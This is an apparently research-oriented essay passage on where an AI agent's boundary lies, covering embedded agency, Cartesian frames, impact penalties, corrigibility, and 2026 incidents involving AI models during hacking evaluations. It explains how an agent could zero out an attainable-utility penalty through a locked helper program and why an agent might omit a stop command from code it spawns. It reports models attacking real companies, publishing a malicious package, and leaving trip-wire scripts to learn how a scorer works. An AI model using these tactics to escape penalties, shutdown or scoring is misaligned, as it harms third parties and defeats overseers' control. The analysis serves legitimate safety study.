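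An agent that treats its copy as part of the environment can also make worse choices. In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the original and the copy each choose whether to wait for a delivery slot or pay to jump the queue. If both wait, each gets 3 points, and if both jump, each gets 1. If only one jumps, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that takes the copy's choice as fixed will jump, since jumping earns 5 rather than 3 if the copy waits, and 1 rather than 0 if the copy jumps. But if the two run the same program on the same information, they will choose alike, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 each. Demski and Garrabrant remark that the answer depends on how the agent draws the boundary around itself, because it may regard itself as controlling both choices or only its own. Experience may not help the agent decide between these views. If both have always jumped,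 the history fits an environment where the copy always jumps just as well as one where the copy does whatever the original does.

The copy runs with the same access as the original, so it can also edit the original's settings. If it does, the original's later actions no longer come from the maximisation that the original's plan assumed, and the formula has no term for this change.

Language models are computable, so the gap in AIXI's list does not literally apply to them. But they face a similar problem of size, because an agent with limited memory can't hold an exact simulation of a full-size copy of itself together with the rest of the world.

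Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agents as having no well-defined input and output channels, being smaller than their environment, being able to reason about and improve themselves, and being made of parts similar to those of the environment. These four features depend on one another. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and the agent's output then enters the world in more than one place.

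Reasoning about oneself causes trouble even without a copy, as in Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows its own source code may take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0" had a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because "I take the ten" would be false and in logic a false condition implies anything. So a proof of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a sentence is provable if one can prove that a proof of it would make it true. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore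 finds the proof and takes the five. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and since the agent never takes the ten, it never finds out what it would have got.

The problem remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take the ten gives that action probability zero, so calculating what would follow from taking it means dividing zero by zero. The causal test in the previous section also depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An overseer can find this out more easily from outside, by replacing the agent's action in a test run and observing the result.

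### Joint AIXI

An obvious fix is to predict actions in the same way as everything else. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this fails, so Wyeth and Hutter analysed a variant of AIXI that does this, called joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI uses a weighted mixture like AIXI's, but each hypothesis covers the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so it gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, as well as its percepts. To predict what would follow an action, joint AIXI conditions on that action, so merely considering an action shifts the weights. If the agent considers waiting in the queue, more weight goes to hypotheses under which programs like it, including the copy, tend to wait. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

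They then tested it in one of the simplest possible worlds, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They chose this echo world for its simplicity, but a copy of the agent that received the same inputs and reported each of its choices would produce the same pattern.

Ordinary AIXI learns the echo world whatever actions it takes. This world is one of its hypotheses and predicts every percept with certainty, so the probability AIXI's mixture gives to the entire run of percepts never falls below that hypothesis's starting weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI, this probability falls to zero under some infinite sequence of actions. Their proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. The theorem shows that in some sequences every second bit copies the one before it, a pattern a person would spot almost at once, yet a universal predictor's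 probability for the copied bit doesn't converge to 1.

Solomonoff normalisation, a small change to the arithmetic, helps. In this kind of mixture, the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1, because some programs may stop producing output. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so if the right symbol has 0.6 and the wrong one 0.1, they become about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept tends to 1 in any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether something similar holds when the environment involves chance is an open question, and they think the result they rely on is unlikely to generalise.

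The negative result covers only the case where an adversary chooses the actions, and no program can compute the harmful sequence. When joint AIXI runs on its own, it may never produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They assume an adversary because joint AIXI's actions don't come from the distribution it uses to predict them. It predicts its actions as if some program were generating them, but selects the real action by a maximisation that lies outside its hypotheses. The edge has therefore moved, and now separates the part that predicts from the part that chooses.

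### Other ways to put the agent inside

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program consults the same oracle. In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used one to build a version of AIXI that can consider environments containing other agents of its own kind, so its hypotheses include the copy on the second machine. An ordinary program can also approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how such an agent would treat its own repeated self-improvement.

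Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future behaviour and looks one step ahead to choose the best action given that prediction. But it uses separate mixtures for policies and environments, so Meulemans and colleagues classify it as an agent that models itself, but not as part of its environment.

Orseau and Ring went furthest in embedding the agent in its environment, in a 2012 paper on space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Anything may overwrite those bits, including the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt it's a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It also doesn't help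 an overseer decide which bits to label as the agent.

Meulemans and colleagues replace environments with universes, which assign joint probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts. Their agent has a single mixture of universes, from which it derives both a self-model that predicts its next action and a model of what follows from each action. This resembles joint AIXI, but the prediction model's hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same model, which restores the grain of truth. They also require every action to have a nonzero probability, which avoids dividing zero by zero.

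These agents can cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. They reason this way because they favour shorter programs as hypotheses, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They therefore give the universe with similar agents a higher prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues give AI systems built on the same base model as an example of such similarity. If present-day agents reasoned this way, two runs of one model could coordinate without exchanging messages, and an overseer who looked only for messages would miss the coordination. The theorems are about idealised agents, though, and don't establish that any existing system does this.

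Even this model divides the universe in two when the agent has to choose. To find the best policy, Meulemans and colleagues replace the self-model with a policy that the planner can vary freely, and leave the rest unchanged. An agent that chooses among options seems to need to vary one thing while holding another fixed.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* bases its classification of agents on a Cartesian boundary, but calls such boundaries "part of the map, not the territory". It describes an agent that tries to follow the kind of decision rule a human overseer would approve of, rather than trying to obtain approval by any means. This agent has no direct reason to manipulate the overseer. But if it starts to regard the whole universe as itself, its preference about its own decision rule becomes a preference about the state of the world, and the protection against manipulation is lost. A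 safety property can therefore depend on where the agent draws its own boundary.

### Cartesian frames

In a Cartesian frame, the boundary between an agent and its environment is a modelling choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. One can write this as a table with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. The same set of worlds can have many frames, each dividing those worlds between agent and environment in a different way.

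Suppose the furniture maker's agent chooses between oak and pine. A script then either sends the order or holds it, and the supplier either has the wood in stock or doesn't. If the script is part of the environment, the table is:

| | Script sends, in stock | Script sends, out of stock | Script holds, in stock | Script holds, out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose oak | Oak arrives | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives |
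| Choose pine | Pine arrives | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives |

Moving the script to the agent's side changes the rows and columns but not the facts:

| | In stock | Out of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Choose oak, script sends | Oak arrives | Nothing arrives |
| Choose pine, script sends | Pine arrives | Nothing arrives |
| Choose oak, script holds | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives |
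| Choose pine, script holds | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives |

The last two rows are identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues count such duplicates as a single option. Internalising something means moving it from the environment to the agent, and externalising it means the reverse.

The tables differ in what the agent can guarantee. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant says that an agent can ensure a property of the world if at least one row has that property in every column. It can prevent the property if at least one row has it in no column, and it controls the property if it can do both. The agent can ensure that nothing arrives only when the script is inside it, by holding the order. When the script is outside, either choice may lead to a delivery. The agent can't ensure that oak arrives in either table, since the supplier may be out of stock.

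Garrabrant defines an agent as observing whether a property holds if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of doing one when the property holds and the other when it doesn't. He proves that, apart from degenerate cases, an agent can't both observe and control the same property. If it could, it could choose to make the property false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is a contradiction.

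When the copy reports back to its original, its order can therefore be something the original observes or something the original controls within a single frame, but not both. AIXI's definition treats the order as an observation. An overseer who wants to treat it as the agent's own act needs a different frame, and can no longer say that the agent merely learns of it.

Frames don't include time explicitly, but they can represent it. Rohin Shah's summary of the theory in the Alignment Newsletter uses chess as an example. Before the game, a player can choose all her moves. By her third move, she can no longer change her first two, but she can take her opponent's first two into account. Externalising the moves she has already made gives the frame for that point in the game. Similarly, a script that the agent can't stop once it is running belongs inside the frame while the agent is deciding whether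 to start it, and outside the frame for every later decision. This agrees with the control test, under which the agent's capacity to affect the script dropped from 1 bit to 0 after it started.

### Sub-agents and commitments

Engineers use "sub-agent" for a run or model that another agent starts or directs to do part of its task. In the theory of Cartesian frames, the term is more general and doesn't require one agent to start or direct the other. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020) explains that one agent is a sub-agent of another if it is playing a game whose stakes are what the other agent does. For example, a footballer is a sub-agent of the team because the team's play depends on what the footballer and the teammates do together.

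The agent without its script is a sub-agent of the agent with it in this sense. We can write the world as a function f(x, y, z) of the wood, the script's setting and the stock. The smaller agent chooses x, and the larger one chooses x and y. Garrabrant and colleagues call the smaller agent a multiplicative sub-agent because the larger agent's options are the product of the smaller agent's options and the script's.

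An agent that makes a commitment becomes a sub-agent of what it was before. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. The seaside road is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The highway is worth 5 and the country road 6 in any weather. If she commits to not taking the country road, the row for that option is removed from the matrix that represents her choices. She faces the same weather with fewer options, and can guarantee herself only 5 instead of 6. The committed driver is an additive sub-agent of the original driver, because adding the row back restores the original. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that every sub-agent in their theory is a member of a team that the larger agent could become by making a commitment.

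A commitment here means deleting a row, for whatever reason. If the furniture maker withdraws its agent's permission to order more than £500 of wood, the restricted agent is a sub-agent of the unrestricted one. Treating the restriction this way lets an overseer compare a cut in permissions with the removal of a tool. Both reduce the agent's options, but the environment stays the same under a spending limit and grows when someone else takes over the tool.

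Two parties can each be a sub-agent of the other, so a sub-agent isn't always the smaller or subordinate party. In another of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. As a team, Alice and Bob can choose cake or pie, and Alice is a sub-agent of that team. But if Alice commits to not delegating, Bob's preference no longer matters and her table matches the team's, so the team is also a sub-agent of Alice. An agent that can act alone or hand a task to a helper model is in Alice's position, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether the agent is part of the team or the team is part of the agent.

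### What frames leave open

One can use Cartesian frames to work out exactly how two boundaries relate, including whether one agent is a sub-agent of another, what guarantees an agent loses when a tool is moved outside its boundary, and whether a record has enough detail to tell two arrangements apart. As an example of the last, Shah imagines Alice and Bob, each of whom can press a button. Their separate tables are enough to reconstruct the team only if the description of the world includes who pressed the button. If it covers only whether someone pressed it, a third person might also have been able to press it. This gives overseers a reason to record which run or program took an action as well as the result.

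Frames don't determine which boundary to use. Shah points out that one can internalise things the agent has no power over. Internalising the weather in a frame where Alice chooses a restaurant gives a valid frame for an "agent" that decides whether it rains. An overseer could likewise internalise the purchasing clerk. This would be algebraically valid, but the table would then show an agent that can guarantee no payment goes out, when in reality the clerk makes that choice.

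Cartesian frames take choice as given. Each row of a frame is an option that the agent can freely pick, and the theory has no test for whether it can. Shah applies a frame to the atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. He picked an unnatural example so that readers would think about the underlying rule, which clearly doesn't require anything we would ordinarily call an agent. He also warns readers not to expect a method for finding the agents in a neural network. Garrabrant says the theory is about what agents could do, not what they do or should do.

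The 2021 version also lacks probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. Without probabilities, it treats a clerk who follows the agent's requests 99 times in 100 the same as one who follows them once in 100, because the agent can't guarantee the result in either case. An overseer would therefore need another way to decide what the agent can steer, perhaps the control test, before using frames to work out what follows.

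The choice of frame can also affect how an agent behaves, because a penalty on the agent's own influence may not count what a helper outside the agent's boundary can do.

### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, tries to find the boundary by measurement. He defines an organism's boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket, and intends the definition for use in AI safety. A Markov blanket is a set of variables separating the inside of a system from the outside, such that once their values are known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) introduces the idea with a person and an environment that have a boundary between them and each influence their own future.

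Critch's blanket is directed because it has a passive part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the outside. It is approximate because real boundaries leak. With V for the inside, A for the active part, P for the passive part and E for the environment, the inward leak at one moment is the mutual information

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

where V′ and A′ are the values of V and A at the next moment. This is how much the environment reveals about what the system will do next, beyond what one could already tell from the system and its boundary. If it is zero, nothing gets in except through P.

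For the furniture maker's run, V would be the model's computation and its context, P the tool results it receives and A the requests it makes. If the nightly price-checking program is also counted as part of V, the leak is above zero, because the prices it reads affect the inside without passing through P. Adding the program's price feed to P removes the leak. This is the part of the approach that is useful for monitoring, since it shows that an overseer who extends the agent to include the program must also start recording what the program reads. A Cartesian frame that puts the program on the agent's side doesn't show this.

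The measure requires probabilities for whole histories of the system and its surroundings, which an overseer of a new agent will rarely have. Critics have also objected that a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, which makes it hard to use for anything that moves. Applying it to an agent that starts on one machine and continues on another would require a rule for when the old blanket ends and the new one begins.

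## The helper that an impact penalty does not count

A reward usually covers only part of what a designer cares about. A robot rewarded for moving boxes loses no reward if it knocks over a vase on the way. An impact penalty is a term in an agent's objective that penalizes the changes it makes, so that it avoids damage the designer never thought to list. One kind penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve, which also discourages it from gathering power. Measuring what the agent could achieve depends on where the agent ends.

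### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) expect designers to get rewards wrong and correct them later. But correcting the reward doesn't restore an expensive machine that a factory robot has already broken. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one once somebody works out what it is.

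They call their method attainable utility preservation. As well as its main reward R, the agent has a list of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals it might have had. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could expect if it took action a and from then on did its best to earn that reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. The penalty therefore adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal. The agent maximises

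R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The designer chooses λ, which Turner and colleagues loosely interpret as how much the designer suspects R is wrong.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and tested the agent in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. As few as five random goals were enough to make the agent careful, apparently because a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals at once.

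The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from the people coming to switch it off can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

A comparison with a single idle step still misses some gains. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With Turner and colleagues' discount, staying on forever is worth 250 points. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249, because the agent can still disable it at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1, although the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have lost it about 250 points. In the tests, a version of the agent that learned without a model of its world did disable the switch. The proposed remedy is to compare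 longer stretches, in which the agent does nothing for several steps.

### A helper outside the measurement

Stuart Armstrong, who has designed impact penalties, described a different gap in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), using an invented case with a single auxiliary goal.

The furniture maker's agent earns 1 point for collecting timber prices. The auxiliary goal is to have as many orders as possible placed in a day, no matter who places them. With its present supplier accounts, the agent could place 10 orders a day. It needs many more accounts to collect all the prices, and with those it could place 50.

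If the agent opens the accounts itself, the number of orders it can place rises from 10 to 50. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 40 / 10, or 2 points, which is more than the task earns, so the agent doesn't open them. But it could write a helper that opens the accounts, collects the prices and never places an order, whatever anyone tells it. The agent can still get only 10 orders placed, so the penalty is zero and it earns the task's 1 point. If the agent and helper both set out to place orders, they could place 50.

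| What the agent does | Orders it could get placed | Orders it and any helper could place together | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Opens the accounts itself | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Builds a helper that obeys it | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Builds a helper with a fixed program | 10 | 50 | 0 |

The measured ability stays at 10 because Q holds the helper's program fixed. To calculate Q, one supposes that the agent drops its task and does all it can to get orders placed, while everything else, including the helper, follows its usual rules. This treats the helper as part of the environment, in keeping with the Cartesian picture that Demski and Garrabrant criticise.

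For this to work, the agent must above all give up control of the helper. If it could tell the helper to buy timber, or rewrite the helper's program, the agent could get 50 orders placed and the charge would be 2 again. In Armstrong's example, the agent therefore locks the program before the helper can move, because a nearly finished helper that it could still reprogram would add to the agent's own ability. The agent may also have to weaken itself. If the helper's work involved placing 5 orders a day, the total within the agent's reach would rise to 15, and the agent would have to cut its own limit to 5 to bring the total back to 10.

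Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing, so its action at every step is ∅. The two terms in the penalty are then equal, and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

Armstrong also describes a version of the problem without a helper. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In a Cartesian frame, this is a commitment. The agent gives up options it never meant to use and is no longer penalized for having them.

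With one auxiliary goal, all this is easy to arrange. Turner and colleagues used thirty by default, and a helper would seem to need very fine control to keep thirty abilities at their old levels. Armstrong's answer is a helper that watches the agent and stays out of its way whenever the agent pursues an auxiliary goal. Each measurement describes what would happen if the agent pursued one of these goals, so all thirty stay roughly the same. The agent never actually pursues one, so the helper is free to act. One reader objected that this is circular, because the agent's best action depends on the helper's response, which depends on the agent's best action. Armstrong replied that the two are cooperating and could agree on a signal.

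The argument rests on worked examples and some mathematics, and nobody in this exchange reports an experiment. The grid worlds of Turner and colleagues don't test it, because the agent there can only move or stand still and so can't build a helper. Armstrong accepts that building a helper may incur some penalty, but the agent only needs that penalty to be smaller than the one it would incur by doing the work directly.

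Simpler limits have the same weakness. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong imagines an AI that must achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles. It can use a few of them to start a helper that has no such limit. A company that caps tool calls per run has a similar problem if a run can start other runs with their own caps.

### Proposed repairs

A designer could penalize the agent for what it and its helper can do together. In the example, this would bring the penalty back to 2. But the designer only gets 50 by supposing that the helper places orders, which its program never does. Armstrong compares such a helper to a boulder rolling past a button. The boulder can't turn aside and press the button, because its momentum determines where it goes, and a helper with a fixed program can't depart from that program either. A designer who asks what the helper "could"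 have done, but doesn't ask this about the boulder, has already decided that the helper belongs in the sum.

The designer also has to decide when a helper starts to count. Suppose the helper is the model at the other firm, which could already place 40 orders before the furniture maker's agent contacted it. If the pair counts from the start, their joint ability is 50 before and after, and the penalty is zero. If the pair counts only from the first message, the measured ability rises from 10 to 50, and the agent is penalized for the increase.

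Another repair is to change the baseline, so that the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, instead of comparing each action with one idle step. The agent then can't bring the penalty to zero just by going idle. In Armstrong's analysis, this restrains the helper a little. If the helper is about to place extra orders, the total within the agent's reach rises, and so does the penalty. But the restriction is weaker than the designer wanted, because the helper only has to refrain from placing more orders, while the agent must not even become able to place them.

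A penalty for losing ability works better under this baseline. If the helper took over the agent's own accounts, the agent could no longer reach 10 orders and would be penalized for the loss, unless the helper still obeyed it. Armstrong concludes that helpers mostly defeat penalties meant to stop an agent from gaining power, but not those meant to stop it from losing options.

This baseline has its own fault, which Turner and colleagues illustrate with a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would be gone if the robot had never acted, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to throw the vase away after collecting the reward. They chose the single idle step as their baseline to avoid this. With either baseline, someone has to define what it means for the agent to do nothing. If the helper is part of the agent, the agent is acting when its helper opens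 accounts, even if the rest of it sits idle, so the zero penalty is a mistake.

One could also drop the comparison with inaction and penalize ability itself. A commenter on Armstrong's essay points out that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from helpers.

Defenders of attainable utility preservation have suggested using the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal. Building a helper to collect prices makes it more likely that somebody will collect them, so it should register as a gain. This closes the gap in the table. But if the agent could build the helper one step later with almost the same result, building it now makes little measurable difference, as with the off-switch. The penalty is also still zero while the agent is idle.

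The remaining repair is to detect helpers and forbid or penalize them. *The subagent problem is really hard* doubts that anyone can define what to look for. It asks whether a corporation would count, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. In an earlier essay, *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong proposes looking for importance instead. In a snapshot of the world, the agent is the part that someone concerned with the future would find most valuable to know about or change. If importance suddenly drops in one place and rises in another, the agent may have created a helper. The method could also show whether the agent still controls the helper, because if it does, changing the agent's aims would still be valuable.

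This might work for a superintelligent system about to transform the world, which is the case Armstrong had in mind, but a price collector on a company server would hardly stand out. An agent could also make its behaviour depend on many irrelevant details, so that they all looked important. Armstrong proposes checking whether those details would matter if the agent were absent, but that requires identifying the agent first.

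The counterfactual test, which builds on the definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues, assigns the helper with the fixed program to the agent, even though the impact penalty does not count it. If the helper's actions had different effects, the helper would behave the same, but the agent would have written its program differently. A helper that adapted to its effects would count as a separate agent, and the designer would still have to decide whether the penalty should count it.

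In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong also considers restricting an AI to a set of outputs that it can't use to build a helper. That would rule out an agent that writes programs or letters.

Readers of Armstrong's 2020 essay disagreed about how much an impact measure has to settle about responsibility. One compared the agent and its helper to parents and a son who breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on the son's age and many other things, and people have developed a complicated web of rules to decide. Another reader replied that responsibility is a red herring and that the conceptual solution is quite simple. The second reader may be right about a penalty that measures changes in the world itself, but that view is harder to defend for a penalty that measures a particular agent's abilities.

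### Requiring helpers to be safe as well

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) instead places conditions on what an agent builds. An agent is corrigible, in the paper's sense, if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or shut it down. Among other conditions, it must keep correction and shutdown possible even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too. In the formal version, the agent's objective must give it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.

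An overseer needs to know less to apply this requirement than to apply an impact penalty. The overseer only has to list what the agent has created and check that each item stops when told to, without working out what the agent and a helper could do together. A price collector that stops when told to passes, however many accounts it has. But the requirement as stated covers only what the agent creates. It leaves out the model at the other firm and the purchasing clerk, because both already existed.

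Soares and colleagues found that even this limited requirement is hard to build into an objective. They studied an agent with a normal goal, U_N, and a second goal, U_S, which takes over if somebody presses a shutdown button. If shutdown scores worse than normal operation, the agent has a reason to prevent the press, and if it scores better, the agent has a reason to cause one. They therefore add a compensation term to U_S that makes the expected score the same either way. For each first action a, the term is

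f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Suppose the agent is writing the nightly price-checking program. Without a stop command, the program scores 10 points on the normal goal. Adding the command takes a little time, which lowers the score to 9.9. If somebody presses the button, U_S gives 100 points when everything stops and 0 when the program carries on. Without the stop command, the compensation is 10 − 0, so the total after a press is 0 + 10, or 10. With the command, the compensation is 9.9 − 100, or −90.1, so the total is 100 − 90.1, or 9.9. The agent therefore leaves the command out. It would do the same if U_S gave a million points for a full stop, because the compensation cancels whatever U_S gives.

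When somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down as the designers intended, but the program keeps running. Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had a version of the technique that avoids this failure. However, that version makes agents act as if they held false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

A designer could explicitly penalize an agent for creating other agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues consider this approach generally unsatisfactory, because an agent with a reason to build such agents would search for ones that the definition doesn't cover. They compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather have an agent that never has an incentive to build them, though they don't know how to make one.

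A helper that is an exact copy of a corrigible agent is less worrying, because copying is easier than training something new and the copy inherits the agent's dispositions. But if the inherited impact penalty refers to the original agent's abilities and not the copy's own, the copy is as unconstrained as the helper in the table.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), combines corrigibility with an impact penalty. Nayebi argues that no single reward can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues across a certain broad class of environments. The proposed agent therefore has five separate objectives in strict order of weight:

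1. deferring to humans
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. a low-impact term based on attainable utility preservation
5. the task itself

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience or lying. Nayebi claims that for agents that create other agents, this puts a limit on the probability of any safety violation, even if the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

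In the one-round version of this design, the impact penalty compares features of the world, such as whether the off-switch works, instead of what the agent could achieve. A helper that broke the switch would raise the penalty no matter who controlled the helper, but one that opened forty supplier accounts would raise it only if one of the chosen features covered accounts.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the requirements after somebody has tampered with it, but one can check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps. An overseer asked to approve a successor of unknown design may therefore have to approve it for a fixed period and then check it again.

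Soares and colleagues leave open how much effort an agent should put into making sure that its creations will stop. The effort can't be unlimited, since the agent might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could shut down. They also ask what shutting down would mean for an agent that has started constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days after the command to stop.

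## Code that keeps running: the Anthropic package incident and the Morris worm

Soares and colleagues asked what shutting down would mean for an agent that had already started other processes. In July 2026, one AI agent published a software package that ran on computers it didn't know existed, and other agents left scripts that sent messages after the agents had stopped. A graduate student had faced a similar problem in 1988, when he released a program onto the internet and couldn't stop it.

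### The package published by Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three of the company's AI models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to find secret information hidden on a fictional company's network. The instructions stated that this was a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

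The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Both acted on their targets directly, so a record of their actions covers most of what happened. Mythos 5 is a more useful case here because it published code that other people's computers then ran.

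The code was a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It ran on 15 outside systems, and through one of them Mythos 5 got into a security company's database. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages in closed-off environments to check them. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

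PyPI's security systems removed the package before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, dates the package's publication to 18 July. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to start reviewing old test runs on 23 July. It went through 141,006 runs, identified the three incidents within a day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

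### Scripts that outlast their authors

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also deliberately left code behind. They were taking a hacking test at OpenAI, and many of them tried to find out how the automatic scorer would check their answers. An agent shut down when it submitted its work, so it couldn't find this out for itself. Some agents left a script that would react to the scorer and send a message to a board that the agents shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) calls these scripts trip-wires. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, counted 351 trip-wire messages between 6 and 13 July. The count is approximate because it relies on automated sorting of a very large archive.

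An agent that left a trip-wire gained nothing from it and risked spoiling its own score. One agent wrote that leaving a script would be "altruistic". Several early trip-wires gave false alarms because the agents that wrote them had set them off by accident and had to post corrections. Others worked. On 11 July, one sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to aim their own scripts better. The agent that had first proposed the idea deleted its own trip-wire minutes before submitting because it decided the risk was too high for what the others might learn.

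### Stored code, commanded processes and uncommanded processes

Code that an agent leaves behind can be in one of three states:

- Stored code is a file that does nothing until something runs it.
- A commanded process is running code that its author can still stop or redirect.
- An uncommanded process is running code that takes no further instructions from anyone, though somebody may still be able to switch off the machine.

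The same code can pass through all of them. A trip-wire began as a few lines in a file. Once the agent that wrote it started it, it was a commanded process for as long as that agent could still delete it, and one agent did delete its trip-wire. A trip-wire that was still running when its agent submitted its work and shut down became an uncommanded process.

The package is harder to classify because it existed in many copies. The copy on the registry was stored code. Mythos 5 published three versions, so it could still change what the next computer would install, but a new version doesn't change copies already running elsewhere. Those copies were commanded processes if Mythos 5 could send them further instructions, and uncommanded if it could only wait for what they sent back, even though it was still working.

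The causal, counterfactual and control tests give different results for these states:

| | Causal effect of writing the code on whether it runs | Does the code change its own rule? | Author's remaining control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code | The chance that something will run it | No | Full control of its contents, while the author can edit or delete it |
| Commanded process | Full | No | Up to 1 bit through a stop command |
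| Uncommanded process | Full | No | None |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone will install a package. Publishing it then has an effect of 0.3 on whether the code runs. Until someone installs it, an author with access to the file can rewrite or delete it. Once the code is running without a stop command, the author loses that control. An overseer who waits for a visible effect before inspecting the code will therefore tend to be too late to act through the agent.

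The counterfactual test is usually a thought experiment, but Anthropic came close to carrying it out. Its researchers took the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, changed the evidence at chosen points and let the model continue from there. When they inserted a line stating that the model was dealing with a live computer on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The package could not respond to evidence in this way. It would have run the same code on a real machine as on a simulated one, so by this test it belonged to the agent.

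Weaker evidence, by contrast, hardly changed how often the model went ahead. Adding technical signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. So whether the agent's policy responds to the effects of its code depends on how plainly someone tells the agent about them. An experimenter who tried only the weaker evidence would have concluded that neither the model nor the package adapted, at least to whether the harm was real.

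An uncommanded process is part of the agent under the causal and counterfactual tests, but outside it under the control test. An appeals court considered a similar case in 1991.

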